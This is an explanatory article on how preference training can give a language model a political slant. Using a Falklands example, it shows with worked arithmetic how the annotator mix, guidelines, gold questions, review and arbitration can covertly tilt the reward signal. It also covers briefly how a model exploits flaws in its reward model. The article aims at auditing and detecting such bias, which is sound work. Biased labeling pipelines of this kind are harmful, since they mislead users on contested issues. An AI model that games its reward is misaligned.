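# How annotator nationality and labeling guidelines can give a language model a political slant

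## From human comparisons to a model's stance

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, first learns to predict the next word in a vast collection of text. This makes it fluent and gives it information, but doesn't determine how it should answer a question. Developers decide that afterwards, and one of their main methods has been to pay workers to compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developers then adjust the model to give more answers like the ones the workers picked. This is called preference training, though the technical literature mostly calls it reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

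A worker who gives such judgments is an annotator (companies also say labeler, rater or tutor), and each recorded judgment is a preference label. The labeling guidelines are the written rules and examples for what annotators should prefer. The choice of annotators and guidelines mainly affects the quality of answers to a question about cooking, but for a question about a border it can also determine whose version the model repeats. This can happen even if the people who hire, instruct and check the annotators don't intend it.

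### One prompt through the pipeline

Suppose a user asks a model who owns the Falkland Islands, which Britain governs and Argentina claims as the Malvinas. To collect a preference label, the developer has its model write two accurate answers. One describes the islands as a British Overseas Territory whose residents voted almost unanimously in 2013 to keep that status, and mentions in its last line that Argentina disagrees. The other describes a sovereignty dispute that goes back to 1833, when Britain took control, and adds that the UN General Assembly has called on both governments to negotiate.

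An annotator reads the two answers side by side, with the guidelines available, and chooses one. The exact procedure differs between developers. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) reviews the public documentation of six model families from five companies and describes several variants. OpenAI's annotators for InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, ranked four to nine answers at a time, and the company then split each ranking into pairs. In the same year, Anthropic's workers chatted with a model and picked one of two replies at each turn.

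Suppose the annotator picks the answer that leads with British status. The label then goes through quality review, which covers everything that happens to it between the annotator's click and the training run. A reviewer may accept it, send it back or overrule it. If several people judged the same pair, someone merges their votes or an arbitrator decides. Developers may also discard some labels at this stage. Anthropic in 2022 kept only comparisons in which the worker had expressed more than the weakest available preference, and OpenAI dropped ties.

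Preference datasets also tend to hide disagreement between annotators. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) point out in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* that the major public ones either had one annotator per item or merged several opinions into a single label. They cite an analysis of two other datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, which found disagreement in more than 30% of items and classed fewer than a quarter of those cases as pure error. An annotator from Buenos Aires and one from London could both read the Falklands answers carefully and still choose differently.

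The record of each comparison contains only the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected one. It doesn't include the annotator's reason for the choice, which may have been the mention of the vote, the shorter sentences or the side the answer took.

A reward model is trained on many such records to grade answers automatically. It is usually a language model whose last layer the developer has replaced with one that outputs a single number, the score. Training raises the scores of chosen answers relative to those of rejected ones. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) give the formula in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which the next section explains, and conclude from it that comparisons determine only the differences between scores. No particular score therefore represents a neutral answer. If most annotators prefer the British framing to the Argentine one, the reward model will score the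 British framing higher, and nothing in the model will mark that preference as a slant.

Liu and colleagues take their running example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on answers from many models. A user asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered Jacob Zuma. Another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the user preferred that answer. Unlike the Falklands label, this one corrects a mistake, but both have the same format, and the reward model has no way to treat them differently.

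The chat model is then trained using these scores. It writes new answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chat model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The algorithm also penalizes straying far from the starting version, because the reward model is imperfect and the chat model may otherwise learn to exploit its flaws. After enough rounds, the chat model tends to open with the British Overseas Territory line. It may also lead with the position of the state in control when answering about disputes that no annotator saw, because the reward model scores features of an answer, and answers about other territories can share this feature.

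Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the chat model directly on the chosen and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the starting model as the baseline. Annotators still influence the result, because DPO starts from the same labels. Some developers combine DPO with a reward model. Chalkidis reports that Alibaba trained Qwen 2 with DPO on a stored set of preference pairs, then used a reward model to pick the best and worst of the model's new answers to make further pairs.

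However, a model can be slanted even if its annotators were not. Xu and colleagues think the text used in the first stage of training probably influences a model's ideological tendencies even more than annotation does, so it is hard to infer anything about annotators from a finished chatbot alone.

### Accurate answers that take a side

Political slant here means a consistent tilt towards one side's claims, framing or omissions on an issue that people or states contest. The answer that leads with British status is slanted in what it puts first, which name it uses for the islands and which facts it omits. Checking it against an encyclopaedia would reveal no false statements, though the same check would catch an answer that said Argentina has never claimed the islands.

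Researchers have long measured political slant without asking whether a text is true. A common method in economics uses only vocabulary. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) takes word and phrase weights from speeches in the 2021 US Congressional Record and uses them to place Reddit comments on a scale from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative).

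OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) distinguishes five kinds of bias in chatbots. A model can dismiss the user's viewpoint, amplify it, present political opinions as its own, cover only one side where several legitimate ones exist, or refuse to engage without a valid reason. The company adds that bias may appear "even when individual facts are correct". One-sided coverage is the closest to the Falklands case.

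A single answer is weak evidence of political slant, because a model's stance can change with the wording of the question. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on contentious topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. They swapped the contested terms in each question without changing its substance. The swap reversed the side a model supported in 16.9% of matched pairs for open-weight models, which anyone can download, and in 4.2% for closed ones. A user who writes "Malvinas" may therefore get a different answer from one who writes "Falklands", so a claim that a model is slanted needs evidence from many prompts that use both sides' terms.

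Choosing a baseline for measuring the tilt is harder. The British government says it has no doubt about its sovereignty over the Falklands, and on that view an answer that opens with a "dispute" already favors Argentina to some degree. OpenAI had a mild version of this problem, in that even the reference answers it created to illustrate its standard of objectivity did not score zero on its bias scale. According to Google's documentation for Gemini, which Chalkidis quotes, answers should be neutral and grounded in authoritative consensus, and should give several perspectives where no consensus exists. In preference training, the annotator or whoever wrote the guidelines still has to decide whether there is a consensus on the Falklands.

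### Who does the labeling

Large developers buy much of this work from intermediaries. Some, such as Sama and TELUS Digital, are outsourcing firms that employ or contract staff for a client. Others, such as Mercor and Scale AI, run online platforms that pay contractors by the task or project. The reviewers who check the annotators' work may work for the intermediary or for the developer. A labeling supplier is whichever organisation recruits, instructs and reviews the annotators.

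In *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, published by the Dutch research centre SOMO in March 2026, Silva counts at least 30 intermediaries that supply data work to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Amazon appears to use 18 of them, and Google and Microsoft 15 each. Silva worked from public sources and calls the list likely incomplete. The list covers every kind of data work, so it does not show how many of the 30 firms supply preference comparisons for chat models. Twenty have their headquarters in the United States, but many such firms recruit worldwide, so this is weak evidence of where the annotators are from.

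The employment contract also does not show who controls the work. For *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*, Arends (2026) interviewed a woman in Nairobi whom Sama employed to train AI systems for Meta. Sama tracked her attendance, but she did the work in Meta's software. She said Meta cleared the task queues on the night a Swedish newspaper published an exposé of its smart glasses. In April 2026 Sama announced more than 1,000 redundancies after Meta ended the engagement. The detail comes largely from one worker, and neither company had replied by publication, but her account describes Meta controlling the tools and the flow of tasks while Sama supplied the workers.

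Companies care who owns their suppliers. When Meta announced in June 2025 that it would buy 49% of Scale AI, Google quickly moved to cut ties with the firm, reportedly to keep Meta away from Google's data and business strategy, according to Silva. Nobody seems to have publicly asked whether a new owner could also influence the labels.

Working conditions affect how carefully annotators read a guideline about sovereignty. The Communications Workers of America, a union, and its partner TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States for the union's report *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. Of these, 87% said they regularly got tasks they weren't adequately trained for, and more than half of those who worked to a time estimate felt it was often too short for accurate work. The union campaigns for these workers and the sample is small, so the percentages may not hold across the industry.

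Outsiders can see very little of this process. Amazon, Google and Meta refused in 2025 to disclose which annotation services they used. Chalkidis graded the documentation of each model family on ten questions, from 0 for no information to 4 for open-science standards, and found high-quality disclosure only in early GPT, Claude and Llama projects. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, among the fullest, describes about 40 contractors hired through Upwork and Scale AI. Chalkidis places 53% of them in Southeast Asia and 17% in the United States. OpenAI selected them partly for how well their rankings agreed with those of its own researchers. Anthropic's annotators all worked in the United States the year that paper came out. Later releases come with less information or none, and for Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen, Chalkidis found nothing on how the companies chose or prepared annotators.

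The grades are one reader's judgment of public documents up to the summer of 2025, but a newer document fits the pattern. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 has one short section on crowd workers, who do "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing" through data work platforms. The section names no platform or country and gives no headcount. The first obstacle to finding out whether annotators' nationality tilts a commercial model is that developers do not publish the nationalities.

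### How much of the grading is still human

Developers have handed much of the comparing to models. In AI feedback, a model produces the preference labels by following written principles or a scoring rubric. The best-known example is Anthropic's constitution, which sets out principles for Claude. Meta's Llama 3 team wrote that models generated most of its training data, which Chalkidis takes as a sign of where the field is going. Mathematics and programming are easier to automate because a program can often check the answer. Because no program can check an answer about the Falklands, the developer has to rely on a person's judgment or on a model with instructions.

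Those instructions increasingly take the form of a rubric for a single prompt. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes a scheme in which a model breaks the user's request into separate criteria, a judge model rates each one "yes", "part" or "no", and the weighted sum becomes the reward. A heavily weighted criterion such as "mentions the 2013 vote" would have much the same effect as a pool of annotators who prefer answers that mention it.

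Rubrics are often based on human choices. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) generates rubrics from pairs that already carry a preference label, and refines or discards any rubric that fails to reproduce the label. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) rewards a rubric-writing model when its rubric ranks the report people preferred above the one they rejected. Both methods would carry over a slant in the original labels because they test rubrics by their agreement with those labels. One advantage for anyone worried about slant is that a rubric consists of sentences a person can read and object to, unlike a reward model's score.

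Other work relies less on people. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the model being trained also writes the rubrics. But *EnGRICH* (October 2026) uses human critiques to improve a model that grades answers. These are research methods, and they do not show what any company does with its flagship model.

By their own accounts, both companies combine human judgment with other methods. Anthropic trains Claude Opus 5 towards the values in its constitution and still pays people to select preferred answers. To test for political bias, OpenAI assembled about 500 prompts on 100 topics and created reference answers. It used these answers to check and refine the instructions for a grader model, a version of GPT-5. Using that grader, OpenAI estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show signs of political bias. The estimate depends on OpenAI's own definition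 of bias and its calibration of the grader. Because the topics came largely from US party platforms, the estimate is also little evidence that ChatGPT is unbiased on the Falklands.

People still write the principles, calibrate the graders, and set the standard for a good answer on contested topics. The number of human labels on political prompts used to train a current model is unknown. The newest documents in the survey by Chalkidis contain no information about whether or how the companies use human labels. If the human share has fallen, the remaining people probably have more influence. A partisan line in a shared grading instruction can affect every score, while one partisan annotator among forty, doing an equal share of the work, affects a fortieth of the labels.

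### The consortium case

Suppose several states train a model together. They split the cost of the computers and agree on the text for the first stage of training, and one state with a large educated workforce does the labeling. This hypothetical arrangement resembles the commercial one, with a state agency in place of Sama or Scale AI. If the labeling state supports Argentina's claim to the Falklands, it could influence the model's stance through its choice of labelers, the instructions they get, and the way reviewers treat their work.

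If the agency recruits only in its own country, many of its annotators may have learned at school that the islands are the Malvinas. That could shape which of the two answers sounds balanced to them, even if nobody instructs them.

Guidelines can slant a model whatever the annotators' nationality. For example, a seemingly harmless rule to begin answers about territory with the history of the claim favours the answer about the Falklands that starts in 1833. Vague rules can also cause a slant. Lodoen and Orchard (2025) note in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that unclear instructions can introduce systematic bias as well as poor labels. The looser the rule, the more the labels depend on who applies it, and Anthropic's 2022 project mostly let its workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit.

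Review can undo or reinforce the slant from both annotators and guidelines. The agency's reviewers might send pro-British choices back for a second look and approve the others. They might write the gold questions (test items with a fixed "correct" label) so that annotators who lean towards Britain fail them and lose work. An arbitrator from the same agency might settle split votes. An official could take each of these steps in good faith and without making a false statement.

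The other members receive the finished pairs, a chosen answer and a rejected one for each prompt. The pairs don't show whether the annotator pool, the guidelines or the reviewers produced the choice. To find the cause of a slant, the members would need records of where the annotators came from, which version of the guidelines they used, and what each of them chose before a reviewer changed it.

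## What the mathematics of pooled labels predicts

A file of finished pairs contains choices but no scores, so a developer needs an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives the probability that a person prefers answer X to answer Y:

P(X over Y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(X) − r(Y)))

Here r(X) and r(Y) are the rewards that the reward model gives the two answers, and e is about 2.718. The right-hand side is the logistic function of the gap between the rewards, r(X) − r(Y). People choose X half the time when the gap is 0, 73% of the time when it is 1, and 88% of the time when it is 2.

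In training, the developer knows which answers won and uses this formula to find the rewards that make those results most probable. If many people judge the same pair and X wins a share p of the comparisons, the best-fitting gap between the two answers' rewards is ln(p / (1 − p)), the natural logarithm of X's odds of winning.

Few pairs of answers get many judgments, so the reward model has to generalize from features that answers share. In the simplest version that Liu and colleagues describe, the language model turns each answer into a list of numbers (4,096 for LLaMA 7B), and the reward is a weighted sum of those numbers. Fitting the weights is a logistic regression on the differences between the lists for the two answers in each pair. The same weights apply to every prompt, so a preference about the Falklands can spread to other territorial disputes.

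### From scores to answers

Preference training then looks for the chat model with the highest average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting version. The penalty is β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The best solution has a simple form:

π(X) ∝ π_ref(X) × e^(r(X)/β)

π(X) is the probability that the trained model gives answer X to the prompt. π_ref(X) is the same probability in the reference model, the frozen starting version. The sign ∝ means "proportional to": dividing each result by the total over all possible answers makes the probabilities add up to one. β is a positive number that the developer sets. A large β keeps the model close to where it started, and a small one lets it chase the reward. DPO aims at the same solution.

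With only two answers, the two formulas combine into one:

new odds of X = old odds of X × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

If the model starts from even odds and β is 1, an answer that wins 60% of comparisons appears 60% of the time. If β is 0.1, the exponent is 10 and small majorities become large ones. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) imagines a pool in which 60% of annotators like direct answers and 40% like caveats, and argues that the trained model will simply favor directness. The formula gives this result at β = 0.1, where the model would give the direct answer 98% of the time.

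### A worked example

Of the two accurate answers about the Falklands, X opens with the dispute of 1833 and Y opens with the islands' British status. In this example, annotators from member A, the state that does the labeling, prefer X 80% of the time, and annotators from everywhere else prefer it 45% of the time. These rates are invented, and only surveys of annotators can show how much real national groups differ.

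If a fifth of the pool comes from A, X wins 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 45% = 52% of comparisons, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.08. If three fifths come from A, X wins 66% and the gap is 0.66. The table shows how often a model that started at even odds would give X after training.

| Pool | X wins | Reward gap | Model gives X, β = 1 | Model gives X, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody from A | 45% | −0.20 | 45% | 12% |
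| 20% from A | 52% | 0.08 | 52% | 69% |
| 60% from A | 66% | 0.66 | 66% | 99.9% |
| 20% from A, and review discards 30% of labels for Y | 61% | 0.44 | 61% | 99% |

The annotators' opinions are the same in the first and third rows, and only the mix of people differs. At β = 0.1, that difference moves the model from mostly Y to almost entirely X. Y wins the majority only when A's share is below one seventh.

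The last row keeps A's share of the pool at 20% but changes how the labels are reviewed. Out of 1,000 labels, 520 favor X and 480 favor Y. If reviewers discard 30% of the labels for Y as careless and accept every label for X, 520 labels for X and 336 for Y remain. X now has 61% of the labels, although every remaining label is sincere. On this pair, the review has the same effect as raising A's share of the pool from 20% to 45%.

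Discarding labels adds a fixed amount to the reward gap, regardless of the annotators' opinions. The amount is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the share of X labels kept to the share of Y labels kept, here ln(1 / 0.7), or 0.36. If reviewers discarded the same share of labels on both sides, even 30%, the gap on this pair would not change.

The result also depends on the reference model. If that model gives X 10% of the time, perhaps because most of its English training text describes the islands as British, then at β = 0.1 the 20% pool raises X to 20%. With the lopsided review, the same pool raises it to 90%.

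The size of the reward gap matters as well as its direction. The 20% pool and the 60% pool both rank X above Y, but at β = 0.1 the model gives X 69% of the time with the 20% pool and 99.9% of the time with the 60% pool. This contradicts the claim in *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) that any two reward models with the same preference rankings would train a language model to the same result. The claim becomes true only as β approaches zero and the model always gives the top-ranked answer.

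### Why real training moves less cleanly

In practice, a reward model is trained on one label for this pair, or none, rather than on the 52%, so it has to estimate the gap from similar pairs. The answers in those pairs also differ in length, tone and detail. If answers that open with the dispute happen to be longer, the reward model may learn to favor length instead, and the political preference would then appear as higher scores for long answers on every topic. Noise can also hide a small preference, although one that recurs across thousands of prompts can be clear even with one label per prompt.

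The chat model can also give many answers besides X and Y. It may produce one that mentions both the vote and the dispute in its first sentence, and that answer might score higher than either.

The exponential formula describes the result of perfect optimization, and developers stop training well before that point. Proximal Policy Optimization, the algorithm many of them use, is designed to limit how far each update can move the model. A published value of β means little by itself because only the ratio of reward to β matters, so halving all the rewards has the same effect as doubling β. Later rounds of training may also change the model's answers.

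For these reasons, the percentages in the last column are poor forecasts for any actual chatbot. The arithmetic on the labels is more reliable. If the pool has more annotators from A, or the review is harder on Y, X wins more often in the data the optimizer receives, regardless of what the optimizer does later.

### What a labeling supplier can change

X's win rate on a topic is the average rate at which each group's members choose X, weighted by the group's share of the labels on that topic. A supplier can change the shares, the rates, or what happens to the labels afterwards.

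Recruitment changes each nationality's share of the labels. To see this change, the other members need each annotator's nationality and label count. A headcount is not enough, because one person may produce ten times as many labels as another.

Routing changes the shares on one topic without changing the overall pool. Suppose 20% of all annotators come from A, but the supplier sends territorial prompts only to them, perhaps because they read Spanish and many of these prompts are in Spanish. X now wins 80% of the time on those prompts. A report on the whole workforce would still put A's share at 20%. The difference would show up in the log of which annotator received which prompt.

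Translating the guidelines can change how often annotators choose X. Annotators using the English version might be told to favor answers that mention a dispute where it is relevant, while those using a translation might be told to favor answers that begin with it. If that raised the rate among annotators from outside A from 45% to 55%, X would win 60% overall. It would be useful to have a record of every language version, with its dates and users, and a translation back into English by somebody who doesn't work for the supplier.

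Gold questions can affect both shares and rates. An answer key that favors X lowers the share of labels from annotators who prefer Y, because more of them fail the test and are dismissed. Those who stay may learn to choose X on other items too. The test items, the answer key, the pass rates by group and the list of dismissals would show this. The answer key is probably the quickest to check, since a reader can see whether it marks one answer to a political question as correct.

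When a reviewer returns a label and the annotator switches it, one side loses a label and the other gains one, so the effect is larger than if the label were discarded. If reviewers in the example sent back 30% of the labels for Y and every annotator switched, X would win 66%, the same as with a pool that is 60% from A. The switches can be detected only if the annotator's first choice is stored with each revision and the reviewer's comment. Even then, it would be unclear whether the annotator was persuaded or just wanted to get paid.

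Arbitration matters most where opinion is evenly divided. If two annotators drawn at random from the 20% pool judge every pair, they will disagree about half the time. X still wins 52% if the arbitrator rules for it in half of those cases, but 77% if the arbitrator always does. To detect such a bias, the members would need both original votes alongside each ruling.

Each of these records would also help an honest supplier clear itself. But the records must cover enough comparisons, because telling a 61% win rate from a 52% one takes a few hundred labels on similar prompts.

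### Hidden context and the Borda count

The reward model receives none of these records. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for any information that affects the labels but doesn't reach the reward model. The annotator's identity is hidden context because developers pool the data anonymously. The labeling criterion is also hidden context. Two annotators who read the same instruction differently are in effect labeling for different goals, and there may be no record of the difference.

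A reward model fitted in the usual way provably ranks answers by their Borda count, a quantity from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of beating the other answers in the set. The proof assumes unlimited labels, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model flexible enough to fit any set of scores.

The Borda count can rank one answer above another that most annotators prefer. Suppose the Falklands pair gains a third answer, Z, which is a clumsy version of Y that also opens with British status. Suppose also that 60% of annotators rank the answers X, Y, Z, and 40% rank them Y, Z, X.

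- X beats Y 60% of the time and beats Z 60% of the time, an average of 60%.
- Y beats X only 40% of the time but beats Z every time, an average of 70%.

Y therefore gets a higher reward than X, although most annotators prefer X to Y. Without Z in the set, X would have gotten the higher reward. So whoever chooses which answers are compared has some influence on the result. In the usual pipeline that is the developer, whose model generates the answers.

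The Borda count also doesn't reflect how much people care. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. These high-income customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Suppose 80% of the customers lose 1 point of benefit from reading about the grant and the other 20% gain 10. Mentioning the grant would then help by 1.2 points on average, but an answer that mentions it would lose four out of five comparisons with one that doesn't.

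The learned ranking matches the ranking by average benefit if each person's departures from the average view are independent from one answer to the next and follow the same distribution for every answer. Ordinary carelessness may come close to meeting these conditions. A national leaning does not, because someone who likes answer X more than average for political reasons will probably like answer Y less than average for the same reasons.

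Siththaranjan and colleagues show that even unlimited comparisons don't always contain enough information to recover the ranking by average benefit, so a better algorithm can't solve the problem in general.

They propose a way to detect the problem. Their reward model estimates a spread of scores for each answer instead of a single score, and a wide spread suggests that something hidden affects the labels. They tested it on Anthropic's 2022 data, in which workers judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. When trained on each half separately, one version of the method attributed 89% and 77% of the variation in scores to the answers themselves. When trained on both halves together, it attributed 53%, even though the training data did not indicate that there were two criteria.

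A consortium could use such a method to find topics on which its annotators disagree, but not to identify who disagrees with whom. The method would also be of little use after a review that had removed most of the labels on one side, because the remaining labels would show little disagreement.

### How much pooling can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, quantify the damage with a measure called distortion. They assume that every user gets a benefit between 0 and 1 from each answer and compares answers by a personal Bradley-Terry model, in which the gap between two answers' scores is the difference in benefit times a constant, s. This constant measures how reliably people choose the answer that benefits them more. The paper calls it β, but it is unrelated to the penalty weight above. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best average benefit any permitted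 model could reach to the average benefit the trained model reaches, so a distortion of 1 would be perfect.

If each person gives one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(s/2) × (1 + e^−s) / (1 − e^−s)

however many people take part. Suppose someone would pick the worst possible answer over the best one 1% of the time. Then s is about 4.6 and the limit is 2.34, so the best available guarantee is 43% of the achievable benefit.

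The proof uses two groups that differ in how strongly they care about the answers. A small group gets a benefit of 1 from one special answer and nothing from the rest. A large group gets nothing from that answer and a small benefit from each of the others. For the right group sizes, every answer wins exactly half its comparisons, so the labels look the same as if nobody cared which answer won. Something similar could happen with the Falklands if the islanders cared enormously about the wording and a much larger public had a slight preference the other way.

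Nash learning from human feedback, a less common training method, achieves the limit. It looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix beats on average in head-to-head comparisons. Standard RLHF and DPO, which are equivalent in this analysis, do worse. With no penalty for moving away from the reference model, the distortion of RLHF can be about twice the limit when s is large, and it is proven never to exceed the square of the limit, which is about 5.5 in the example. With the penalty, the distortion can grow exponentially in s. If the answers in a pair are not drawn independently, the distortion has no bound.

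The exponential case comes from pairs of answers that annotators rarely compare. Suppose they almost always compare X and Y with some third answer and hardly ever with each other. The reward model will fit the common comparisons well but may get the order of X and Y wrong. That mistake does little harm if the chat model can switch to the third answer. But if the reference model almost never produces that answer, the penalty keeps the chat model choosing between X and Y, where the scores are least reliable.

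These are worst cases, and Gölz and colleagues don't claim that ordinary data look like them. They also analyze one prompt at a time, without modeling how preferences carry over between prompts. Most important for a consortium, they assume that the annotators are a random sample of the people the model serves. A pool recruited in one member state breaks that assumption, which is a problem separate from the distortion they analyze.

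*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents a method for systems that know which groups each person belongs to. The method gives different users different answers and achieves the optimal limit on distortion for every listed group at once, even when groups overlap. If nearly all members of a group share a favorite answer that the model is free to give, the group's distortion approaches 1. In a test using people's ratings of four coffees and simulated comparisons, the worst-off group's average distortion was 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning.

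For the Falklands, that could mean opening with the dispute for users in Buenos Aires and with the islands' British status for users in London. Both publics might be satisfied, but the consortium would have avoided its disagreement about what a shared model should tell everyone. The method also requires data on group membership in both training and use, and preference records usually omit it. If the groups' views don't differ, knowing who belongs to which group doesn't improve the worst case.

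Whoever trains a single model for several groups has to choose a rule for combining their preferences. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, fit a separate reward model for each person and then merge them with a formula that has one adjustable setting. At one extreme the merged reward is the least satisfied person's, in the middle it is the average, and at the other extreme it is the most satisfied person's. If response X is worth 1 to person A and 0 to person B, and response Y is worth 0.4 to each, the average favors X (0.5 to 0.4) and the least-satisfied rule favors Y (0.4 to 0).

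Every way of merging conflicting preferences seems to contain a value judgment, and the setting in the formula from Park and colleagues is a clear example. People sometimes cite Arrow's theorem, which shows that no method of combining rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions, as proof of the stronger claim that such a choice can never be fair. Gârbacea, who invokes the theorem as motivation, concedes that its formal conditions don't carry over directly, since Arrow dealt with rankings of separate options and RLHF optimizes continuous scores.

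### Annotators who vote strategically

Everything so far assumed honest labels, but Borda counting rewards a well-known kind of dishonesty. In the three-answer example, X loses to Y even though 60% of annotators prefer X, because Y always beats Z. If that 60% claimed to prefer Z to Y, Y would beat Z only 40% of the time, its average would drop to 40%, and X would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that annotators have an incentive to misreport their preferences.

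*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies methods that fit each labeler's rewards separately and then combine them. In one example, two labelers judge answers on two qualities, which could be attention to the dispute and attention to British status. The first labeler values only the first quality, and the second labeler values only the second. One answer has half a unit of each quality, and another has three quarters of a unit of the first and none of the second. If both labelers report honestly, the balanced answer wins with a total of 1 against 0.75. If the first labeler pretends to dislike the second quality as much as they like the first, the balanced answer's total falls to 0.5 and the other answer wins. The first labeler's real benefit then rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the second's falls from 0.5 to zero.

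In the worst case, one strategic labeler can ruin the result of an existing method almost completely by exaggerating about a feature that nobody cares about. A strategyproof method prevents this by making honesty always each labeler's best policy, but with k labelers, any such method can end up with as little as 1/k of the achievable benefit. The proof uses a classic theorem about voting, by which a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options, and neither kind of rule serves a large group well.

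The proposed compromise is to take the median of the labelers' estimated preferences, one feature at a time, and to allow for error in the estimates. An extreme report moves a median much less than it moves an average. The gain from lying shrinks as each labeler provides more comparisons. If the number of labelers also grows, the result approaches the best possible one. This depends on rewards being a weighted sum of known features and on the model being able to adjust each feature independently. Large language models may satisfy neither condition.

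Park and colleagues instead charge labelers for influence. Labelers report how strongly they favor each candidate answer, as a set of probabilities, and the designer sets each labeler's cost so that honest reporting is the best strategy. The scheme assumes that labelers weigh this cost against how closely the merged opinion matches their own. It may suit individual contractors, but a government that cares about sovereignty might simply pay for the influence. Kleine Buening and colleagues also consider financial incentives impractical in many real settings.

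Strategyproof rules protect against false labels, but in the worked example every retained label was true. The rules do not protect against a supplier that chooses the labelers or decides which honest labels survive review. The guarantee for the median also covers only a labeler who deviates alone. A coordinated majority can put the median anywhere, and in the consortium case all the labelers work for the same member.

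## Surveys of annotators: do country and politics change ratings?

The worked example used an invented gap between member A's annotators and everyone else. Several research groups have measured real gaps by having people of known background rate model answers or other text. Most of that text was about everyday or offensive subjects, so the results are only indirect evidence about how annotators would rate answers on the Falklands.

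### PRISM: 1,500 people and 21 models

The earlier example about the president of South Africa came from PRISM. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants. Their American and British samples roughly match the census on age, gender and ethnicity. In other countries, they ran 33 separate national studies so that countries with many Prolific workers wouldn't dominate.

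In late 2023 the participants filled in a survey about themselves and then talked to chat models. Each was asked to have six conversations: two about anything, two about something that reflected their values, and two about something people in their community or country disagree on. Up to four of the 21 models answered the opening prompt, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The best-rated model continued the conversation. The 1,396 people who reached this stage had 8,011 conversations. They had no guidelines on what makes a good answer, so the ratings reflect their own preferences.

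Because participants wrote their own prompts, their background could affect their questions as well as their ratings. Kirk and colleagues sorted 70% of the opening prompts into 22 topics and tested whether gender, age, region of birth, ethnicity and religion predicted the topic. About 11% of the relationships they tested were statistically significant, at a threshold where chance would produce about 1%. For example, people born in the United States asked about abortion more often than people from any other region. Still, people of very different backgrounds often asked nearly the same thing. In one cluster of almost identical prompts, seven religious and seven non-religious participants all asked whether God exists.

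The researchers then ranked the models by how often each beat the others on the same prompt. Google's PaLM 2 came second overall but sixth among participants in the United States. The smallest Llama 2 model fell from seventh to fourteenth in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose from fourteenth to seventh in Africa.

Some of this movement is probably noise. When Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 participants at random from the whole sample, the top ten models scored close together, so two groups of that size could easily rank them differently without any national difference. Results also varied with the subject of the conversation. Zephyr 7B, a small open model, did well in conversations on controversial subjects and worse in unguided ones, while Claude 2 did the opposite. A model's rank is only indirect evidence of political slant, because people may like the length or tone of its answers. Participants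 gave lower scores to refusals and higher scores to longer answers, although these and other stylistic features explained only 6% of the variation in scores.

In a further simulation, a small group chose one model for everyone. Groups of 10 to 100 Americans picked the model they had rated highest on average, and the researchers checked how the rest of the population had rated it. Smaller groups were more likely to make a poor choice. A group of 100 men tended to choose worse for the population than 100 people from the full sample. A group of 100 white participants chose better for the population on average, but worse for non-white people. These comparisons show that it matters who is sampled, but they don't measure the effect of nationality because they all took place within one country.

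### Similar countries, different people

A cleaner test of nationality gives annotators in each country the same prompts and answers. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 15,000 people, with nationally representative samples of 3,000 each from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for productivity tips, and picked one of four answers to each.

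For most prompts, the answers varied along one of two scales derived from the World Values Survey, a long-running international opinion study. One scale runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular and rational ones. The other runs from economic and physical security to self-expression. Zhang and colleagues chose one answer for each end of the prompt's scale and one balanced answer, and used the default answer from the model Llama 3.3 70B as the fourth.

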